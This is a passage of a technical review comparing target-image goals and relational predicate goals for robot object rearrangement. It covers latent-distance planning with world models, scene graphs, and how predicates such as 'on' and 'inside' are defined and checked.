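# Relational goals and target images: two ways to tell a robot what arrangement of objects to reach

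## Goals as sets of acceptable arrangements

A robot that moves objects for a person needs to be told how those objects should end up. Its designers can specify this with coordinates for each object, a sentence in ordinary language, a photograph of the finished scene, or a list of relations that must hold among the objects, such as "cup on saucer". A photograph and a list of relations can express the same wish but allow different arrangements, because the photograph specifies nearly everything in the camera's view, whether or not anyone cares about it, while the list specifies only the relations it contains.

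A small scene shows the difference. A cup, a saucer and a spoon start out on a table, with the cup on the bare tabletop and the spoon to the right of the saucer. The user wants the cup on the saucer, and does not care which way the handle points or whether the saucer slides a few centimetres in the process. The user would object if the spoon ended up on the floor, though few people would think to mention this beforehand.

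### World states and goal sets

Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, put this kind of problem into formal terms. They were proposing a standard task for research on agents with a physical or simulated body: take an environment and bring it into a specified state. Their environments consist of rigid parts, some of them joined by hinges or slides. Each part $i$ has a pose, meaning a position in three-dimensional space together with an orientation, and a world state collects the poses of all $n$ parts:

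$$S = S_1 \times S_2 \times \dots \times S_n, \qquad S_i = SE(3) = \mathbb{R}^3 \times SO(3).$$

Here $\mathbb{R}^3$ is the set of possible positions and $SO(3)$ is the set of possible rotations. A pose takes six numbers, so a world state of the cup scene, which has four bodies, takes twenty-four. Batra and colleagues left out velocity, weight and friction because they use the state space only to describe how the scene starts and how it may end.

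The end need not be a single point in that space. Batra and colleagues allow a whole set of acceptable final states, $S^* \subseteq S$, and this is the goal set: all the world states that would count as success. One convenient way to pin it down, they suggest, is a finite list of predicates. A predicate is a statement about one or more objects that is true or false in a given world state, and the goal set then contains exactly the states in which every predicate on the list is true:

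$$S^* = \{\, s \in S : P_1(s), P_2(s), \dots, P_k(s) \text{ are all true} \,\}.$$

For the cup scene, take $P_1$ = on(cup, saucer) and $P_2$ = on(saucer, table). Infinitely many world states satisfy both. The handle may point in any direction and the saucer may sit anywhere on the tabletop, as the user intended. The spoon may also be anywhere, including the floor. A third predicate, on(spoon, table), would exclude the unwanted states in which the spoon is off the table, but someone has to think to add it.

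Goal sets can be much smaller than this. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) tested simulated robots on stacking cubes and counted a trial as a success only if the cube came within 4 cm of its position in the goal state and the robot's hand within 2 cm of its own. Each of these margins is a tolerance, which is how far something may be from its intended position or angle and still count as correctly placed. "Within 4 cm of this point" is true or false in any world state, so it is also a predicate, and the goal set is a small region around one particular arrangement. Predicates can therefore define either loose or exact goals. A goal is relational when its predicates mostly concern pairs of objects, without fixing their coordinates.

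The two styles can be equivalent in practice. Batra and colleagues consider a saucer that must go on a table, a cup on the saucer and a spoon in the cup. One could define each placement relative to the object below it. Alternatively, the test for the cup could be only that its height is a few millimetres above the tabletop. In a scene with few objects, the saucer may be the only thing that can hold the cup at that height, in which case the coordinate test ensures that the cup is on the saucer without referring to the saucer. If the table also held a book as thick as the saucer, the cup could pass the test while resting on the book.

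A goal set describes only the end of the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a broad treatment of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, separates goals from constraints and preferences using the example of storing a sealed sample container in a cabinet. In its account, reaching the cabinet is an outcome, keeping the seal intact is a constraint on execution, and a short travel time is a preference among acceptable solutions. Carrying a full cup level across the table would likewise be a constraint. The container goal joins five predicates: the container is inside the cabinet, supported, released by the robot and upright, and the cabinet is closed. "Supported" and "released" rule out the case where the robot holds the container at exactly the right spot and never lets go. The same predicates would distinguish a cup that stands on its saucer from one that a gripper keeps pressed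 against it.

### What the agent receives

An agent seldom has access to the goal set itself. In the scheme of Batra and colleagues, a specification function $\phi$ takes the starting state $s_0$ and the goal set $S^*$ and produces the goal $g$ that the agent receives:

$$g = \phi(s_0, S^*).$$

The formula includes the starting state because some instructions, such as "ten centimetres to the left", have no meaning without it. The agent works from $g$ and its own sensors, without access to $S^*$, and it usually cannot observe the world state directly. The experimenter, at least in simulation, keeps $S^*$ and uses it for scoring.

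Batra and colleagues list five kinds of goal that $\phi$ might produce: geometric descriptions, sentences, images, predicates, and prior experience of the finished scene. For the last kind, the agent explores the scene in its finished condition and is later asked to restore what it saw.

An image goal, or target image, is a picture of one finished scen​e that the agent receives as its goal. For the cup scene, it would be a photograph of the cup on the saucer, with the spoon and the tabletop around them. Batra and colleagues call this convenient and informative, since it needs only a camera, but note that an image may underspecify the goal. Objects out of view could be in any of several places, and a picture may not show that one object belongs inside another. If the cup hides the spoon from the camera, the spoon could be anywhere behind the cup that the camera can't see. They suggest using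 several pictures from well-chosen angles to partly address this.

A predicate goal is a set of predicates that the final state must satisfy, for instance on(plate1, table1). The agent's designers have to define each predicate, decide which physical objects the symbols refer to, and provide a function that checks whether the predicate holds in a given state. A detector is a program or network that does this check from sensor data. Here, a relational goal is a predicate goal whose statements mostly concern pairs of objects. It may also require some statements to be false, as in "the spoon is not in the cup".

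Batra and colleagues remark that the predicate format is "not necessarily a natural interface for humans" but can be useful for systems because other kinds of goal can be translated into it. For example, a program might turn a sentence into predicates and then plan and score with those. Their doubt about people seems reasonable, since someone who wants a table laid does not think in terms of on(cup, saucer) and would have to learn which predicates the robot knows.

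A further and probably more important difference between the formats is how they specify the goal set. To make a target image, somebody has to pick one member of the set and photograph it, and the agent must infer the rest from that example. A photograph with the handle pointing left could come from a user who insists on the left or from one who has no opinion about handles, and the agent cannot tell which from the picture. A list of predicates states the rule for membership, which removes this ambiguity but makes the result depend on whoever wrote the list and on how well the detectors work.

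*LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated manipulation tasks for general-purpose AI agents, includes two tasks that differ only in how the goal is specified. Both use the same scene definition, starting states and five predicates for the final state. In one, the agent reads a text description of the arrangement, and in the other it sees a goal image. For both tasks, the scoring program checks the five predicates, accepts any order of work, and gives no credit for a placement that the agent achieved and later knocked out of place. A goal can therefore be shown to the agent as an image and still be scored with predicates, though the agent then has to infer which five facts about the image matter.

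### Embeddings, world models and scene graphs

Current agents that work from a target image usually compare embeddings instead of pixels. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a trained network computes from an image. The video model described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each, about 360,000 in all. The latent distance measures how far apart the embeddings of two pictures are, such as one of the cup on the table and one of the cup on the saucer. No particular number in an embedding is reserved for the cup's position.

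A world model is a learned model that predicts how an action will change a scene or its embedding. Given the embedding of the current view and a proposed movement, such as "close the gripper on the cup's rim and lift", it predicts the embedding of the resulting view. A planner can use these predictions to compare many sequences of movements before the robot moves, then choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the embedding of the target image.

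Relations can be drawn or stored as a scene graph, with objects as nodes and relations as labelled links. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) traces the idea to computer vision, where researchers wanted to record the content of an image in detail, and describes the links as triplets of subject, predicate and object. At the start of the cup scene the triplets are ⟨cup, on, table⟩, ⟨saucer, on, table⟩ and ⟨spoon, on, table⟩. When the robot has finished, ⟨cup, on, saucer⟩ has replaced ⟨cup, on, table⟩. The links have a direction, because a cup on a saucer is a different arrangement from a saucer on a cup. *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (2026) therefore defines a scene graph as a directed graph with a label on every edge. In that definition, nodes may also store a pose, a bounding box or a colour. A goal given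 as a scene graph can therefore include exact coordinates, and it is relational only to the extent that it leaves them out.

Predicate goals are much older than learned world models. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a program that searches for a sequence of operators leading to a "world model" in which it can prove a given goal formula. The term then meant a collection of logical formulas, not a learned predictor. PDDL, a standard language that Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition, also defines a problem by its initial state, possible actions and conditions to achieve.

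### When the goal is the only instruction

For a robot that understands speech, a poorly chosen goal is an inconvenience, because the user can add "and leave the spoon alone" or answer a question about the handle. With many agents that plan using a learned world model, the user can't correct the goal this way. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 learned from about 62 hours of video of a robot arm and the recorded positions of its gripper, with no information about what task the arm was performing or whether it succeeded. It therefore learned to predict the results of actions without learning what anyone wants. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observes that in this family of systems the task enters only through the cost, the score the planner uses to rank predicted futures. If the cost is the distance to a target image, that image is the user's only way to specify what should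 happen.

Planners are still usually given a goal image. The planner in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (November 2026) learns from a fixed collection of images and actions without rewards, then receives a goal image when it is used. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) notes that producing this image often requires a person to first complete the task the robot is meant to do. To pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere, V-JEPA 2 needed three images: the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination, and the cup in place. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) adds that a goal image may give the agent information that nobody would have in real use, and suggests abstract goal specifications for future work.

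Because the task enters only through the cost function, a designer can in principle change the format of the goal and still train the world model without tasks. Li and colleagues did this with language. They trained their model, without any language labels of their own, to predict in an embedding space that already related videos to text. The model completed 87% of 288 simulated tasks with instructions it had not seen before. A relational goal would similarly need some way to decide from a predicted embedding whether the cup is on the saucer.

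Whether the change would be worth making depends on two kinds of error. Let $U$ be the set of world states the user would accept, and $F$ the set that count as success under the agent's goal and its tolerances or detectors. The format can rule out states the user would accept (those in $U$ but outside $F$), and it can let through states the user would reject (those in $F$ but outside $U$). *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of world models for robotic manipulation, covers both errors when it describes goal images as prone to over- and underspecification.

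Both formats can be too strict in some respects and too lax in others. In the cup scene, a target image is too strict about the handle, but it also accepts any position of a spoon hidden by the cup. Relations are too lax about the spoon, but the predicate on(spoon, table), added to keep the spoon off the floor, excludes a spoon resting neatly on the saucer's rim if the detector requires direct contact with the table. Tuning either format does not remove the conflict. Adding a predicate can only shrink $F$, so it may exclude some bad results but can never readmit a good one. Loosening the threshold on the distance to a target image can only enlarge $F$, with the opposite effect. The threshold also cannot be loosened for the handle alone, since a single distance covers everything in the picture, whereas predicates can be added or dropped individually.

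## Matching a target image or its embedding

To use a photograph of the cup on its saucer as a goal, a planner needs a way to search through possible movements and a score for how close each one brings the scene to the photograph.

### From a photograph to a movement

Most planners that use a world model search with a procedure known as the cross-entropy method. With a target image, it works like this:

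1. The encoder computes the embedding of the target image, $z_g$, and that of the current camera view.
2. The planner draws a few hundred candidate action sequences at random.
3. The world model predicts where each sequence would lead, one step at a time, using each predicted embedding as the starting point for the next.
4. The planner scores every sequence by the distance between its final predicted embedding and $z_g$.
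5. It keeps the sequences with the lowest scores, draws new candidates that resemble them, and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. The robot performs the first action of the best sequence, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again from there.

The last step lets the robot recover from small accidents. If the cup slips in the gripper, the next search starts from the cup's new position. The search is large. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) used 300 candidates per round for 30 rounds, or 9,000 imagined sequences per plan.

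For the score in step 4, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, use the mean squared difference between the two embeddings:

$$c(z, z_g) = \frac{1}{ND}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(z_{ij} - z_{g,ij}\right)^2.$$

Their encoder divides an image into $N = 256$ patches and computes $D = 1{,}280$ numbers for each, so the formula averages 327,680 squared differences into one number. A patch of bare tabletop has the same weight as a patch containing the cup. Other planners add up absolute differences or measure the angle between the two embeddings, but they also produce one number for the whole image.

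Systems for robot arms differ in how many goal pictures they need. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled up the V-JEPA 2 approach at Meta and replaced its three pictures for a pick-and-place task with a single picture of the end state. To stage that end state, someone ran the arm through a preset motion and placed the object by hand where the gripper could grasp it. On a real arm, their largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials. In its robot-arm tests, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) specifies each goal with three simultaneous camera views and adds another set of views when a task has another stage. DINO-WM, an earlier and much-copied system, compares the features that DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, computes for each image patch.

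A target image needs no vocabulary, which gives it a practical advantage over a written instruction. Zholus and colleagues also tested a robot policy that takes written instructions, and it succeeded in 53% of the pick-and-place trials but none of the lifting trials. They suspect that the verb "lift" was too rare in its training data. The two systems were trained differently, so their results don't show which format works better, but a photograph of a raised object avoids the problem of rare verbs.

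### A worked example in pixels

The simplest score compares the pixels of the current image with those of the target image. The score used here is the mean squared error, which is the average over all pixels of the squared difference in grey level. Suppose each image is grey, with 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in all), and shows a cup on a uniform background. The cup is a square of 30 by 30 pixels that differs from the background by 100 grey levels, and the target image shows it in its intended place.

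Suppose the cup ends up 15 pixels to one side. It has uncovered 450 pixels of background and covered 450 others, so 900 pixels are wrong by 100 levels each:

$$\frac{900 \times 100^2}{50{,}176} \approx 179.$$

If the cup ends up completely outside its intended place, 1,800 pixels are wrong and the error is about 359. The error is larger, $20^2 = 400$, when the cup is in the right place but the whole image is 20 levels brighter, because every pixel is then off by 20.

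A user who only wants the cup on the saucer may not care about a 15-pixel shift, since the saucer could have slid with the cup. But the score penalizes that harmless shift half as much as putting the cup somewhere else altogether.

The brighter image does even worse, with a higher error for a finished task than for a failed one. This matters most when the robot has to decide whether it has finished. Uniform brightening adds the same 400 to every outcome in which the cup stays in the picture, so their ranking doesn't change, but any threshold low enough to reject a misplaced cup would also reject the correct scene in brighter light. Real lighting is less uniform, and the ranking can change too, because shadows fall on only some parts of the scene and move with the arm.

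The third fault is that the error stops growing once the cup is more than 30 pixels from its place. Up to that distance it grows by about 12 per pixel, and then it stays at 359, whether the cup is 40 pixels away or 150. If all the movements a planner simulates leave the cup farther away than 30 pixels, they get the same score, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. If the arm knocks the cup out of the picture, only the 900 pixels where the cup should be are wrong, and the error drops to 179. A cup on the floor therefore scores better than one 40 pixels from its place.

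An object's size also distorts the score. An arm covering 60 by 100 pixels at the same contrast would contribute an error of about 2,400 if it did not overlap its position in the target image, nearly seven times as much as the misplaced cup. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives this dominance of large objects as the reason latent world models compare embeddings instead.

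### Which faults remain in embeddings

Embeddings probably reduce the lighting problem, but appearance still matters. In one group of simulated tasks, a planner's success rate stayed at 67% under random lighting but fell to 40% when the floor changed colour. The other two faults persist and are easier to measure.

Singh compared latent distance with true distance in TwoRoom, a simple navigation task in which a dot has to pass through a doorway from one room to another. The world model was a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a small system that learns its encoder and predictor together. Singh rendered the dot at recorded positions, encoded the images and compared 7,140 pairs. The correlation between the two distances was only 0.426. Pairs less than 20 units apart already had a mean latent distance of 15.9. The mean rose to 20.7 for pairs 100 to 120 units apart, then fell to 19.9 for pairs more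 than 150 units apart.

This curve has much the same shape as the pixel error curve. On average, a shift of under 20 units is enough to raise the score to about three quarters of its maximum, and beyond 80 units the score provides hardly any guidance. Past 120 units, moving away from the goal can lower the score. When the planner had to reach goals 100 steps away, it failed in 37 of 50 trials, and in 26 of those the dot finished farther from the goal than it had started.

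The embedding still contained the dot's position. A linear formula fitted to the same embeddings recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 would be perfect) and an average error of 1.7 units. The predictions were not the main problem, since their error 75 steps ahead was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved.

Singh then replaced the score and kept the encoder and predictor unchanged. One replacement measured the distance between the positions read out by the linear formula. The other was a small network, trained on pairs of frames from the same recording, that estimates how many steps separate two images.

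| Score | Correlation with true distance | Cost of crossing the wall, at equal distance | Far goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.426 | 4% lower | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.990 | equal | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | 0.819 | 24% higher | 98% |

The step estimate produced the best planner, although it was not the most accurate measure of distance. Two points on either side of the wall can be close together and still many steps apart, and only the step estimate reflected this. But it was also more fragile than decoded positions. With the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers, decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, while the step estimate reached only 34%, because that model's predicted embeddings drifted away from the real ones on which the network had mostly learned. Each of these figures comes from 50 trials in one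 environment, with one training run per model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) independently reports that latent distance fails to capture distance to the goal in TwoRoom, and that a learned estimate of the remaining cost nearly solves the task at a horizon of 25 steps.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos found the same weakness with a different encoder, I-JEPA, which was trained on ordinary images rather than on the task. They also used simple navigation tasks, in which a ball goes through a doorway in DotWall and around a U-shaped corridor in PointMaze. They trained a small adapter that transforms the embeddings before the comparison. Near the goal, the plain latent distance worked well enough for the planner to succeed, so they started there and trained the adapter to score later views in successful runs better than earlier ones. Then they started from farther away and repeated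 the process. Success rose from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in PointMaze, again over 50 trials each. Most of the DotWall gain came from trials that began in the opposite room, where successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25.

Training the adapter required 6,121 practice runs in DotWall alone, and a signal showing whether each run had reached the goal. The starting positions must cover two coordinates for a ball on a plane and twenty-four for the cup scene. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge that their method may require a lot of resources as the number of coordinates grows.

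### From navigation to objects

You et al. extended the comparison to moving objects. They tested four tasks, including one in which a simulated arm moves a cube and one in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block. In all four, the typical latent distance increased with physical distance only over a short range, then flattened out. They attribute this to the embeddings lying close to a curved surface. Latent distance is measured in a straight line, which can be short even when two points are far apart along the surface, as on a folded sheet of paper. They therefore linked each stored embedding to its nearest neighbours and scored a prediction by the length of the shortest path through these links.

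For the most distant goals, the new score raised success from 35% to 51% with the cube and from 13% to 28% with the block. Quadrupling the number of candidates under the old score added at most 3.2 points on any task. In a test meant to rule out bad predictions as the cause, the simulator itself computed the outcome of every candidate. The gap on the cube task widened, with 38% success for the old score and 74% for the new one.

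Even with perfect prediction and a better score, a quarter of those cube trials remained unsolved. You et al. suggest contact as a likely reason. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube can't lift it, but the image looks almost the same as one in which it can. On this evidence, the large improvements in navigation carry over only partly to manipulation.

A planner that scores candidates by their true distance from the target can still fail if it doesn't look far enough ahead. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) ran sixteen simulated manipulation tasks with the simulator as a perfect predictor, scoring candidates by how far the hand and objects really were from the target. Looking five steps ahead, the planner succeeded in 92% of trials when the target was five steps away and in 41% when it was twenty steps away. Reaching a goal may require a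 detour, such as moving the gripper around a cup before grasping it, and a short plan that ends partway through the detour scores no better than a useless one.

More pictures help with this. Alrasheed and colleagues' planner, which uses a learned world model, succeeded in 30% of episodes when given a picture of the finished task. Pictures of intermediate stages, five steps apart, raised that to 76%. But those pictures came from an expert's performance of the same task, and a user who could supply them would have little need for the robot to plan.

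Researchers can also build a better score into the world model's training. In *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation*, Chahe, Cai and Zhou (2026) used recordings from real mobile robots and found that DINO-WM's score was nearly flat around the correct plan. They distorted recorded movements by varying amounts and trained their own model to give larger distortions higher scores. This lowered its average heading error from 9.1 to 7.6 degrees, a modest gain over a version that already had their other improvements.

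None of these repairs can help if the encoder does not represent the objects. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a pushing task with several small objects. LeWorldModel, which had solved 98% of trials with the large T-shaped block, succeeded in 3 of 1,200. Here, the positions of the pusher and the objects could not be recovered from the embedding. Random actions changed only 0.37% of the image at each step, so an encoder that left out every moving body had almost as low a training error as one that tracked them. When Strohm and colleagues also trained the model to infer the action taken between two successive embeddings, success rose to 35%. Most of that came from moving the pusher alone, and success on the hard pushing trials reached only 16%.

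Singh's finding that the information is present and only the score is bad therefore holds only for some scenes. It may or may not hold for a cup on a cluttered table seen from across the room.

### Too much detail or a poor measure of progress

Two complaints about target images are easily confused. One is that a picture specifies too much, such as the angle of the handle and the exact position of the saucer, which affects which final arrangements count as success. The other is that latent distance is a poor measure of progress, which affects whether the robot can reach any of those arrangements.

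If the measure gave the exact number of steps between any scene and the one in the photograph, the robot would reliably put the cup on the saucer. It would then turn the handle to match the picture, because the number of remaining steps would not reach zero before that. A better measure of progress would therefore make the robot more thorough about details that the user doesn't care about. The predicate on(cup, saucer) accepts every handle angle, but it is false until the cup is on the saucer, so it provides no guidance on the way unless the planner can use something more gradual, such as the predicted probability that the relation will hold.

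The navigation studies provide evidence only about measuring progress toward a goal. In TwoRoom, the walls are fixed and only the dot's position changes in the image. The goal is just that position, so the target image has no irrelevant detail. The gain from 26% to 98% is strong evidence against plain latent distance in that task, but not evidence that images are bad goals.

*Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (Goswami, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing excess detail. Its system, WorldDP, also takes a target image, but the encoder produces a separate embedding for each object, and the score leaves out the robot and the background. In a task with three cubes, all three reached their goals in 3% of trials with a score based on the whole image and in 29% with the score based on objects. At least one cube reached its goal in 74% and 93% of trials,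 respectively, though some cubes started close to their goals. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from ignoring the arm and how much from giving small cubes more weight. The object-based score still compares everything the embedding records about each cube, so it is no help to a user who doesn't mind exactly where a cube stands.

An agent could in principle learn which details to ignore. For agents that explore the finished scene, Batra and colleagues suggest also letting them explore scenes that do not meet the goal, so that they can tell which attributes matter. For a target image, several photographs of acceptable results, each with the handle pointing in a different direction, might serve the same purpose. But someone would first have to arrange and photograph the scene several times.

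Goswami and colleagues themselves call the reliance on image goals restrictive and propose language goals as a next step. Strohm and colleagues tried a version of this by training a small network to turn a sentence into a target embedding, which the planner then pursued as before. With these embeddings, the planner completed 84% of the navigation trials, compared with 100% with a picture, but it rarely pushed an object into place from a single sentence. The user no longer has to supply a photograph, but both complaints about the picture still apply because the planner still measures its distance to a single target embedding.

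### What the picture leaves open

A target image can also leave out part of the goal. Suppose the user wants the spoon in a drawer and the drawer shut. A photograph of the finished scene shows the closed drawer but not the spoon, so a robot could match it perfectly by shutting the drawer and dropping the spoon anywhere out of view. The correct and incorrect results would produce identical images, and therefore identical embeddings, so a better encoder or a better measure of progress would not help.

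Open containers cause a milder version of the problem. From the side, a spoon handle that rises above the rim of a cup may belong to a spoon in the cup or to one propped up behind it. A second camera above the table would show which. Current systems often have more than one camera; Zholus and colleagues used one beside the arm and another on its wrist. But extra views also add requirements to the goal. What a wrist camera records depends on where the hand is, so a target image from that camera also specifies the hand's final position, which the user probably never thought about.

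Cameras outside a closed drawer cannot show what is in it. A series of target images could get around this, with one showing the spoon in the open drawer and the next showing the drawer shut, much like the successive goals in *Slot-JEPA*. The robot would then have to put the spoon in before closing the drawer, but the last image still could not confirm that the spoon had stayed there. A relational goal can include inside(spoon, drawer) explicitly, but a detector that has only an image of the closed drawer cannot check that relation either, unless the system keeps a record of the spoon going in.

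## What a relational goal states and how its terms are defined

The goal inside(spoon, drawer) specifies where one object should be relative to another, contains no measurements, and leaves out everything else in the kitchen. Most examples of relational goals combine these three features, so readers can easily credit one feature with an advantage that comes from another.

### Relational, qualitative and partial

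A goal is relational if it describes objects relative to each other, qualitative if it contains no measurements, and partial if it leaves some facts about the scene open. The goal on(cup, saucer) is relational, so the saucer can be anywhere as long as the cup is on it. The goal is also qualitative, so the cup's handle can point in any direction, and partial, so a spoon in the same scene can be anywhere.

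A relational goal can be exact. Batra and colleagues suggest scoring a table-setting task with a threshold on the pose of the cup relative to the saucer, which may cover angles as well as distances. Such a test might require the cup's centre to be within 2 mm of the saucer's centre, and its handle to be within 5 degrees of a flower painted on the saucer's rim. The saucer could still be anywhere on the table, as long as the cup was placed on it this way. If the designer also specifies measured poses for the saucer relative to the table and for the spoon relative to the saucer, the goal determines the whole arrangement. It is then as strict as a list of coordinates, provided the table can't move.

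A goal can be qualitative without being relational, for example when it requires an oven to be on. BEHAVIOR, a Stanford benchmark of 1,000 simulated household activities, has many such conditions. An older version of its documentation gives "cooked" and "toggledOn" as examples, and the current code in *object_state_base* has a separate class for states that need no second object. A goal that sets every switch in a room to on or off contains no measurements and no pairs of objects. If the vocabulary covers only switches, the goal isn't partial either.

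Batra and colleagues point out that a geometric goal need not cover every object in the scene. A goal that gives coordinates only for the cup is partial, but it is neither relational nor qualitative. Like on(cup, saucer), it puts no constraint on the spoon. But it would not be met if the cup had moved along with its saucer, while on(cup, saucer) would still hold.

Designers can also mix the styles within one goal. Isaac Lab Arena's *Object Placement*, which documents a tool for laying out simulated scenes, uses the relation On to put a box of crackers on a table and a second condition, AtPosition, to give the box exact horizontal coordinates. The box's height follows from On.

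With a qualitative goal, the user doesn't have to give measurements, but the program that checks whether on(cup, saucer) is true probably still contains some, such as the largest gap that counts as contact. The designer of the predicate chooses those numbers, and the user may never see them.

### Three blocks and nine predicates

*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) uses only two predicates, "close" and "above". A simulated robot arm moves a red, a green and a blue block. "Close" is symmetric, so it needs one truth value for each of the three pairs of blocks. "Above" has a direction, so it needs two for each pair, six in all. A configuration is the list of all nine truth values, written as zeros and ones.

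Nine values allow $2^9 = 512$ patterns, but most of them are impossible. The red block can't be above the green one while the green one is above the red. Akakzia and colleagues count 35 configurations that the blocks can physically form:

| Arrangement | Configurations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All blocks on the table | 8 | Each of three pairs is close or not |
| One block on another, the third away from both or close only to the lower one | 12 | Six ordered pairs, two places for the third block |
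| One block on another, the third close to both | 6 | Six ordered pairs |
| Pyramid, with one block resting on two | 3 | Three choices for the top block |
| Tower of three | 6 | Six possible orders |

The count depends on what "above" means. Akakzia and colleagues describe the test as the sign of the height difference between two blocks, but the program must also check horizontal position. In one of their example configurations, all three blocks are close together, the blue block is above the red one, and the green one is on the table. The blue block must therefore be higher than the green one, yet the value for "blue above green" is zero.

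If the definition used height alone, a pyramid with blue on top would have the same nine values as blue on red with green alongside, and as blue on green with red alongside. The nine configurations in the pyramid row and the row above it would become three, and the total would fall from 35 to 29. A robot told to build a pyramid could then meet the goal by stacking two objects with the third alongside.

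The agent gives itself a reward only if all nine values match the goal, so each goal has to specify a value for every predicate in the vocabulary. This can be too strict. Suppose the user wants the red block close to the green one and doesn't care about the blue one. The agent can't take that alone as its goal and has to aim for a full configuration, such as red close to green with blue far from both. If the blue block ends up slightly too close to the green one, the attempt counts as a failure, even though the user has what they asked for.

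Akakzia and colleagues paired starting configurations with instructions to change a single relation, such as putting one block above another, and counted the final configurations that would satisfy each instruction. The average was 16.7 of the 35 configurations, with 7 in one test case and 24 in another. Only one of these satisfies a complete goal, so on average a complete goal excludes 94% of the configurations that would satisfy the instruction.

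Their system partly works around this by keeping the instruction separate from the goal. A small network takes the instruction and the starting configuration and generates a complete goal compatible with both. Each attempt still has a complete goal, but if the robot fails to reach it, the network can generate another, so the robot may try a pyramid after failing at a tower. The same approach handles combined instructions. For "A and B", the system takes the configurations compatible with both instructions. For "A or B", it takes those compatible with either, and for "not A", it takes the known configurations that are not compatible with A.

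Complete goals also grow quickly. With one symmetric and one directed relation, $n$ objects require

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + n(n-1) = \frac{3n(n-1)}{2}$$

truth values, which is 9 for three objects and 135 for ten. Akakzia and colleagues suggest that later systems could aim for a subset of the predicates, partly for this reason.

A goal is complete only relative to its vocabulary of predicates. Each of the 35 configurations covers infinitely many world states, because neither predicate specifies how a block is rotated or where the group of blocks is on the table. Adding "aligned" or "left of" to the vocabulary would split the configurations further, and goals that had been complete would become partial.

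### How a predicate gets its truth value

Batra and colleagues list three ways to implement a predicate. A program can apply thresholds to object positions, or it can look up a logical state that the simulator stores, such as whether a microwave is on. Alternatively, a neural network can classify the current scene.

The stored state is the simplest of these, and within the simulator it is always correct about the microwave. In a real kitchen, that state is available only if the appliance reports it. A classifier can learn to apply a word even when nobody knows how to write a rule for its use. But the word's definition is then implicit in the classifier's training examples and weights, so a designer can't inspect the goal set and has to probe it with test scenes.

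Thresholds are easier to examine. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Let $s^{B1}$ be a point near the centre of the first brick, and let $s^{B2}$ be the point above the second brick where that centre should end up. The predicate "stacked" takes the difference between the two points, rotates it into the second brick's frame of reference with a matrix $C^{(2)}$, and checks that it fits inside a small box:

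$$(d_x, d_y, d_z) = C^{(2)}\,(s^{B1} - s^{B2}), \qquad |d_x| < \Delta_x,\ |d_y| < \Delta_y,\ |d_z| < \Delta_z.$$

The rotation is necessary because the second brick can move freely. If the box is longer than it is wide and the brick has turned by 90 degrees, a test along the room's axes would apply the looser tolerance in the wrong direction. "Stacked" is therefore an example of a measured relative pose, although it measures only position. It doesn't directly limit the first brick's rotation, but the studs and a tight $\Delta_z$ probably do in practice.

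Popov and colleagues remark that on a real robot a contact sensor on the second brick could replace this calculation. That would be much simpler, but it would change the meaning of "stacked", and so the goal set, even if the goal kept the same wording. A brick lying askew across one corner of the other would also pass the contact test, but it would fail the box test if the box is small.

Containment needs a different geometric test. iGibson's *Extended States and Logic States*, documentation for an earlier household simulator, defines object A as inside object B if two perpendicular lines through A's centre of mass each hit B in both directions. For an apple in a bowl, two horizontal lines work because the bowl's wall is on every side. But a flower in a narrow vase has its centre of mass above the rim, where no line can hit the vase in both directions, so the flower doesn't count as inside.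 Conversely, an apple on the floor under the exact centre of a square table has a leg in each diagonal direction, so it counts as inside the table if the definition is read literally.

The newer simulator behind BEHAVIOR also uses straight lines to find neighbouring objects. Its *adjacency* check follows lines in 18 directions from the centre of the box that encloses an object: up, down, and both ways along eight horizontal axes. If those axes are evenly spaced, the horizontal lines are 22.5 degrees apart, which leaves gaps almost 12 cm wide at 30 cm from the centre. The check could miss a cup that sits in one of these gaps. A program can reduce this risk by also checking along lines from the cup, since those are less likely to miss a large appliance.

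### Four tests for "on"

Batra and colleagues argue that simple rules may not be enough to define a relation such as "on", because a cup on a table and a clock on a wall have little geometry in common. Their framework therefore lets the scoring program use a network trained to recognise the relation.

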